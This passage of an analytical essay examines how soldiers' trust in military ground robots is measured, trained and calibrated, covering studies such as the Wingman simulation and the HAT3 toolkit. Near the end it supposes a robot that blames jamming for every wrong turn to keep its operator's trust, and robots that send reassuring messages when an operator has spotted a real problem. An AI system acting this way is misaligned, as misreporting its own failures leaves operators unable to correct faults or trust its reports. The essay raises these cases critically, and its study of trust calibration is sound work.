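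Under the proposal, which Government Executive quotes, each marine would get a game console and a removable computer holding the robot's software. The software would start with roughly the knowledge of a marine fresh from infantry school. The marine would train it in a virtual world, then plug the computer into a real robot for exercises and missions. Having watched the software's behaviour develop, the marine should know what to expect from the robot.

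Yurkovich and colleagues tested the idea on 40 infantry marines at Camp Lejeune, North Carolina. One group played a game in which they supposedly trained a small robot. The other group played a game to learn what a ready-made robot could do. A real robot then searched a courtyard and a building while each marine counted blocks on a screen, which stood in for a squad leader's other duties. The researchers recorded how often and for how long each marine looked at the robot's camera view, and treated fewer looks as a sign of trust.

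A researcher secretly drove the robot in both groups, imitating each marine's style of play in the first and following a fixed script in the second. The experiment therefore tested whether marines trust a robot more when they believe they trained it.

The researchers found no clear difference in trust or in the counting task. Marines in the training group spent significantly more time on their game, and there was a hint that those who spent more time were more likely to choose a robot they could train. Bad weather ended the experiment early. Even with 20 marines in each group, the experiment would have missed a difference as large as the 0.71 in Hancock's review more than a quarter of the time. Looking away from the camera is also ambiguous, because a marine absorbed in counting blocks looks away too. Nobody was vulnerable, so it is debatable whether the experiment involved trust in Lee and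 See's sense.

The idea still makes some sense. Brady said that each robot had its quirks, such as looser or tighter controls, and that after four months with one he didn't want to learn another. Robots on active parts of the front in Ukraine don't last that long. A removable computer would partly solve this if the crew could keep it somewhere safer than the robot, or at least keep a copy of its contents. The replacement robot would still have its own quirks, but it would behave in ways the soldier already knew.

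But those habits could be bad ones. The crews who sent supply robots down the same route for half a year would have taught their software to do the same. Personal software would also be harder to share, because if the marine is wounded, someone else has to take over a robot whose behaviour only the marine understands. And an army would have to test thousands of slightly different programs instead of one. It would probably do better to let marines adjust a few settings, such as how far the robot keeps from walls, and give them all the same game to practise in.

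### Keeping the robot out of danger

Carpenter worries that attachment to a robot could make a soldier hesitate. In PBS's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield*, she says some participants told her about holding a funeral for a robot, and that emotional attachment to something will affect a person's decisions. A technician who walks up to a bomb to spare the robot could be killed.

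Her own interviews contain little sign of this. When asked whether danger to the robot had ever affected his decisions, Brady said yes and no. If nobody knew what pulling on something would do, he would send the robot, because losing it was much better than losing a person. He didn't expect to miss any particular robot, as the team had spares, but having to learn the controls of a new one bothered him.

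A soldier may have good reasons to protect a robot. A team with one robot left and no replacement for a week should hesitate to use it for a job that a drone's camera could do. This caution can look the same as affection. One way to tell them apart is to see whether the team still holds the robot back when there is an identical spare in the truck, because scarcity would no longer be a reason to do so but affection would.

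Ukrainian crews seem willing to lose machines, at least when a life is at stake. They kept sending robots for a soldier trapped near Russian positions until one brought him back.

Some attachment is probably useful. Cleaning and maintaining a robot puts its operator in something like a caregiver's role, according to the University of Washington Magazine's *Soldiers, robots share a bond, researcher says*. Wade kept Fido clean and its batteries always charged. A soldier who does this out of fondness gets a more reliable robot than one who doesn't bother.

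The more realistic danger may be that soldiers risk their lives to recover a broken-down robot because they have become attached to it. A crew that has named its robot and brought it back from 20 missions may find it harder to leave in the mud. Soldiers can also have practical reasons to go. Those of Ukraine's 33rd Brigade who walked out to free a stuck robot may have wanted its cargo, or known that they wouldn't get another robot soon. A commander should decide before the run what would justify sending people after the robot.

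## Testing and training an operator's trust

An operator's trust is calibrated when it matches how well the robot does the job. To test this, a trainer has to compare the operator's interventions with the robot's actual mistakes. How a soldier talks about a robot is not a reliable measure, because a soldier can give it a name and still take over at exactly the right moments, or call it junk and still let it drive into a ditch.

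### Scoring 100 legs

Suppose a robot drives 100 legs by itself, and its driving is right on 90 of them and wrong on 10:

| | Robot right (90 legs) | Robot wrong (10 legs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator intervenes | 18 needless interruptions | 6 corrections |
| Operator lets it drive | 72 good legs | 4 missed errors |

The operator catches 60 percent of the errors and interrupts 20 percent of the good legs. The difference, 40 percentage points, is a simple measure of how well the operator tells good driving from bad. An operator who intervened on 24 legs at random would have a difference of about zero and would catch only two or three errors.

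This operator makes the right choice on 78 legs. One who never intervenes makes the right choice on 90, even if they aren't paying attention. Scoring operators by the number of right choices therefore rewards inattention when the robot is usually right.

Which operator does better depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose every intervention takes two minutes, whether or not the robot needed it, and steering by hand always avoids the error. The table gives the minutes lost over 100 legs:

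| Cost of each missed error | Never intervenes | Operator in the example | Steers every leg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes (a wrong turn) | 50 | 68 | 200 |
| 30 minutes (stuck in mud) | 300 | 168 | 200 |
| 300 minutes (a lost robot) | 3,000 | 1,248 | 200 |

Never intervening is best if a missed error is less than four times as bad as an intervention. Steering every leg is best if a missed error is more than 19 times as bad. These limits would be less exact in real driving, because people also make mistakes when they steer, and a robot that stops for a needless check may attract a drone.

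The operator in the example trusts the robot too little on 18 legs and too much on four. Telling the operator to trust the robot more would probably reduce needless interruptions but increase missed errors. The operator needs practice in recognizing which legs require intervention.

Such a record is hard to fill in because when an operator takes over, nobody sees what the robot would have done next. A simulator can rerun the leg without the intervention, but in the field an instructor has to infer this from the robot's planned path. Ten errors are also too few for a precise estimate. An operator who catches six of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent.

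The record also measures reliance rather than trust. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the two ideas differ. A typical test varies how trustworthy a system is and measures how much people rely on it. A trainer could repeat the 100 legs with software that is right on only 70 and see whether the operator intervenes more often and in the right places.

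Decisions that can wait, such as the choice of a route, allow a finer test. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of software that detects cyberattacks on drones, recorded operators' decisions before and after they saw the software's output. One score measures how often operators who were wrong switched to correct advice. Another measures how often operators who were right kept their answer when the advice was wrong. An operator who always follows the software would score perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

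### What each measure misses

Researchers have tried many other ways of measuring trust:

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questionnaire | The operator's stated opinion of the robot | Changes during the run, and what the operator does |
| Intervention log | When the operator stepped in, and for how long | Why, and whether the robot needed it |
| Gaze | What the operator looked at | Whether the operator took it in |
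| Crew speech | Who talks to whom, and any doubts they voice | Doubts that nobody mentions |
| Physiology | Arousal and effort, second by second | The cause, which may have nothing to do with the robot |
| Implicit test | Quick associations that people may not report | Whether the associations affect behaviour |

Trust questionnaires don't all measure the same thing. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two established ones. In one, people estimate what percentage of the time the robot was reliable. In the other, they report, for example, whether the way it moved made them uneasy. The question about movement suits someone standing next to a robot arm better than an operator many kilometres from a supply robot.

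Gaze is hard to interpret as a sign of trust. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026), a review of ways to measure and manage trust, cites a study in which people fixated more after a robot had violated their trust. But people can look longer when they feel secure as well as when they feel uncertain. An operator may also stare at the screen because the road is difficult.

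Webb and other colleagues had also measured how closely people's movements matched those of two robots searching a room with them. Among 22 participants, this synchrony correlated with changes in trust. The method cannot be used with an operator who sits still at a control unit.

### The Wingman simulation

The US Army tried several of these measures together in a simulation of Wingman, a prototype armed robotic vehicle. Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020, *Human–Autonomy Teaming*) ran the real vehicle's software on a virtual gunnery range. They recruited 48 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, but absences, technical faults and lack of time left 24, in 12 pairs.

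In each pair, one cadet controlled the robot's movement and the other controlled its weapon, the same split as at Fort Carson. A retired master gunner from the research team acted as their commander. The cadets had five minutes of training and a practice run, then completed two exercises with five engagements each. Targets stayed up for 100 seconds in the first exercise and for the Army's standard 50 seconds in the second.

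The crews averaged 61 out of 100 in the first exercise and 65 in the second, which was not a significant difference. They reported less mental demand in the second. Every crew did the slower exercise first, so practice may have cancelled out the effect of having less time.

Average ratings of readiness, confidence and trust mostly fell between 5.3 and 5.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. Trust in the weapon's automation was lower, at 4.4 among the gunners and 4.6 among the drivers. In the second exercise, crews that hit their targets sooner trusted that automation more. Schaefer and colleagues call this correlation significant but report a p-value of 0.060, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A correlation of −0.627 across 12 crews would give a p-value of about 0.03, so one of the reported figures must be wrong. Either way, quick hits may have built trust, or crews who trusted the automation may have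 used it better.

The other measures raised more questions than they answered:

- **Speech.** The commander did most of the talking, so the researchers couldn't analyse the conversation as they had in other work. They used the recordings to time the crews instead. The average time from noticing a target to firing fell from about 32 seconds to 20, but targets that disappear after 50 seconds also rule out the slowest shots.
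- **Faces.** Software detected more signs of both happiness and contempt in the gunners. Among the drivers in the second exercise, signs of disgust went with a better reported mood, which suggests that the software's labels don't mean much here.
- **Physiology.** The drivers had higher heart rates, but the gunners reported a higher workload. The researchers also trained software to tell from a wristband whether a cadet was engaging a target. Its best version was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and it used only the movement of the gunner's wrist.

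If a wristband can barely show that someone is shooting, it is unlikely to show whether they trust the robot.

The control stations also logged how often the cadets intervened and how long they relied on the automation. These logs would have been the most direct evidence of reliance, but the published results don't include an analysis of them. The experiment also didn't vary the robot's reliability, so it couldn't test whether trust was calibrated.

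Schaefer and colleagues conclude that measuring trust takes several methods, which is reasonable, although combining measures doesn't help much until someone shows which of them track trust. The researchers also conclude that the crews came close to qualifying after five minutes of training, compared with six months for ordinary crews. That is too generous, because the crews reached the qualifying score in only 58 of 120 engagements, with an expert telling them when to fire.

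### A toolkit and a questionnaire for weapons

The Army laboratory later built software for collecting such measures. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Executive Summary* (Neubauer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) lists four questionnaires about a person's general tendency to trust and six about trust in a particular system. According to the *Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Software Development Documentation and User Guide* (Neubauer, Fitzhugh and colleagues, 2023), version 1.0 can also analyse speech and messages for how much each person communicates, who is central to the network, and what kinds of words people use.

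The toolkit was intended first for researchers and later for trainers and commanders. The planned measures included heart rate, skin conductance, eye tracking and facial expressions, but Neubauer and colleagues acknowledged that several promising measures were not fully validated.

The display marks high trust in green and low trust in red. A commander could easily take green as a sign that all is well, even though the operator might have stopped checking an unreliable robot. The developers recognised this and suggested that a later version might use red for trust that is either too high or too low. The software would then need data on how reliable the robot is on the task, which no questionnaire can provide.

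Another Army group decided that general questionnaires left out too much of what matters in battle. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes work with 114 soldiers at six events, from a tabletop exercise to live firing. With help from West Point, the group wrote questions that compared an armed machine with a "battle buddy" on matters such as covering fire, guarding a flank and not shooting friendly troops.

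They then used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people answer in similar ways. Three of the four groups made sense: following the mission plan, being dangerous or negligent, and comparing well with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust that ran in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that the questionnaire might not measure trust clearly, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

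They deserve credit for publishing this. A commander who saw only an average score from the questionnaire would not have known that anything was wrong with it.

### A preference for the robot dog

Implicit tests try to measure attitudes that people may be unwilling or unable to report. *Testing Implicit Attitudes Toward Prospective Military Reconnaissance Robots* (2025) compared Spot, a doglike four-legged robot, with a tracked ground robot. 113 undergraduates pressed keys to sort pictures of the robots and positive and negative words as fast as they could. They took an average of 877 milliseconds when Spot shared a key with the positive words and 939 when the tracked robot did. The difference suggests a modest preference for Spot.

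The scores didn't correlate with two questionnaires. The researchers took this as a sign that implicit tests reveal attitudes that people don't report, but a simpler explanation is that the questionnaires asked about robots in general, while the test compared two particular robots. Someone who dislikes all robots can still prefer the one that looks like a dog. Asking the students directly which robot they preferred would have been a better comparison. A preference for Spot over a tracked robot also doesn't show that a student would trust either one with a task.

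A field study with Spot shows that a first impression may matter little. According to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, researchers gave the robot to platoons during summer training for 357 cadets. About three quarters of the cadets had never trained with a robot, and their introduction lasted only a couple of minutes. They gave Spot spoken orders while a researcher secretly steered it.

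On a raid, many platoons rolled their eyes at Spot at first but ended up sending it ahead to scout and clear rooms. Other platoons never gave it an order. On a longer attack through thick woods, some cadets were keen to use Spot but soon abandoned it because it was loud, slower than they were, and hesitant on rough ground.

In the second case, which the article treats as a failure to maintain trust, the complaints were about real limitations, so leaving Spot behind may have been good calibration. An accurate introduction, with a demonstration of the robot's speed and noise in the woods, might have let the platoons plan around its limits, whereas a more comforting one would only have delayed the decision to leave it behind.

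### How long operators train

Most courses for ground-robot operators last a few days. US soldiers, for example, trained for two days on the CRS-I. In Britain, the training body Lantra lists a four-day course, not specifically military, with twelve modules on machines from about 50 kilograms to over 2 tonnes. Trainees cover legal matters and how the robots work, drive several of them, and take a written and a practical test.

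Ukraine has several routes:

| Training | Length or form | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3rd Assault Brigade school, basic course | 5 days, mainly for civilians | Programme covers engineering support, supply and combat robots |
| Same school, military course | 11 days | Same fields, with material the school withholds from civilians |
| Army+ phone app | 11 video lessons, tests and an exam | Types of robot, use in a unit, maintenance |

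Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade opened its school for ground-robot operators in March 2025 (Media Center Ukraine, *3rd Separate Assault Brigade UGV Operator School*, 2025). By July, 507 people had gone through it, most of them civilians (Media Center Ukraine, *Ukraine’s 3rd Assault Brigade certifies over 500 in UGV systems operations*, 2025). In December 2025, the defence minister also allowed schools for drone pilots to train and certify ground-robot operators and instructors (ArmyInform, *UAV pilot schools granted the right to train ground robotic systems specialists*, 2025).

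The app reaches more people, but many don't finish the course. In *4,000 service members have started a course on ground robotic systems*, Ukraine's defence ministry says 1,500 of the 4,000 had finished, a lower completion rate than for its other courses. Videos can explain a robot's limits, but they don't let anyone practise taking over from it.

Even the 11-day course is short compared with training for aircraft. *Teaching the humans in the loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026) describes a five-week first course for Ukrainian drone pilots, followed by several weeks in their units and a period shadowing a front-line crew. The person in charge of the shadowing considers it the most important stage. Instructors also practise with experienced operators for two or three days a month to keep up with changes at the front.

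The same approach would suit ground-robot operators. A trainee who sits next to someone like Hornet can see which odd movements an experienced operator ignores and which make them reach for the controls. But many units that need this training have no experienced operator. Euromaidan Press reports that the number of units with ground robots doubled between January and June 2026, and a battalion commander told the outlet that most brigades had no working specialist unit.

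### Failures on purpose

Trainees can't learn when to take over if they never see the robot make a mistake. If the robot is right on 90 percent of legs, a trainee who supervises 10 legs has a 35 percent chance of seeing no errors. If it is right on 99 percent, a trainee who supervises 50 legs still has a 61 percent chance of seeing none. Better software therefore makes it more important for instructors to stage failures.

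The evidence for showing operators failures in training is encouraging but indirect. In experiments by Manzey's and Bahner's groups, seeing failures helped people catch later ones of the same kind, but the experiments used simulated process control, not soldiers operating robots. Still, the results are a good reason for instructors to vary the failures they include, such as a route through a fresh crater, a wrong position on the map, a needless stop at a bush, or a picture that freezes without warning.

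Staging too many failures in training could teach operators to trust the robot too little. A trainee whose robot fails on every second leg may expect the same at the front and interrupt it constantly. An instructor can run one session with frequent failures to teach what they look like, then another with failures at a realistic rate. After each session, the trainee should see the missed errors and the needless interruptions, because an operator who stops a robot may have no other way to learn that it was doing fine.

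Takeover practice should include the whole sequence from noticing a problem to handing control back. Some takeovers should come without warning while the trainee is searching the sky for drones, because an operator who expects a failure will react much faster than they would in the field. The instructor can time how long the trainee takes to understand the situation again and compare that with the few seconds available on a real track.

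Operators also need to practice driving manually, because people can stop improving at a skill that automation takes over, as they did in Manzey's main experiment. A crew could steer one leg in ten by hand on ground where a mistake would do little harm, so that operators don't do all their manual driving in the worst vegetation. Steering by hand takes attention that they might otherwise use to spot drones, so this practice belongs on training grounds and quiet routes.

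### Trust after a refusal

Even a well-trained operator will sometimes see a robot fail or refuse an order. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, studied a refusal with 38 people who played a firefighting game alongside a robot. Halfway through, the robot declined to help for 30 seconds because it was evacuating someone, which the player couldn't see. Half of the players got the message "I'm busy." For the others, the robot explained that it had to help someone leave the building first. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout the game:

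| Message | Before the refusal | Just after it | At the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I'm busy" | 8.1 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Explanation | 8.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

The explanation didn't prevent the initial drop, but trust then recovered almost completely. Players seem to have needed time and more successful work with the robot before the explanation had much effect.

A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, provides weaker support. Trust fell by 6.4 points out of 100 in the first group and 5.8 in the second. Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the first drop was statistically significant, but the two drops are nearly the same size. "I'm busy" is also a rather rude message to receive during a fire, so a polite message that gave no reason would have made a fairer comparison. Players had to use the robot for some fires, so the game couldn't show whether they would have chosen to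 rely on it again.

Other experiments on repairing trust have had mixed results. Webb and colleagues cite work by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot kept breaking trust, and no apology, denial, promise or explanation fully restored it. They also cite a study by Bai and Chen in which an explanation that blamed outside causes repaired trust better than other explanations.

That last result should worry anyone who designs a control unit, because an operator's trust should sometimes stay low after a failure. A robot that reported jamming as the cause of every wrong turn might keep its operator's trust, but the operator would then fail to report a faulty sensor. Soldiers need the true cause to decide what to do next. A robot that was jammed may be fine on another route, but one with a faulty sensor should be sent back.

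### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt argue that teams should aim for "good enough" trust instead of as much as possible. The amount they need changes during a mission. A team may trust a slow robot to map an empty building but not to move among civilians. When trust falls short, the team can try to raise it, or give a person more control so that less trust is needed. When trust is too high for what the robot can do, a timely warning can lower it.

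This is a better goal than maximum trust, because the operator who steers through woodland doesn't need to trust the self-driving mode there at all. The weaker part of the proposal is to have robots continuously estimate their teammates' trust and act on the result. With measures as poor as those in the Wingman study, a robot could misclassify an operator's justified concern as a loss of trust and send reassuring messages just when the operator had spotted a real problem.

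A crew can decide what counts as enough without reading anyone's heart rate. Under the same assumptions as before, letting the robot drive makes sense when:

chance of an error × cost of the error < cost of intervening

If an intervention takes two minutes and an error loses 30, the operator can let the robot drive a leg as long as the chance of an error is below about 7 percent. If an error is as bad as losing 300 minutes, the limit drops to 0.7 percent. An operator who rightly believes that the robot makes an error on 3 percent of firm-track legs should therefore let it drive when a mistake would mean half an hour in the mud, but steer it by hand when a mistake would mean losing the robot. The limit would be lower still with a wounded soldier aboard.
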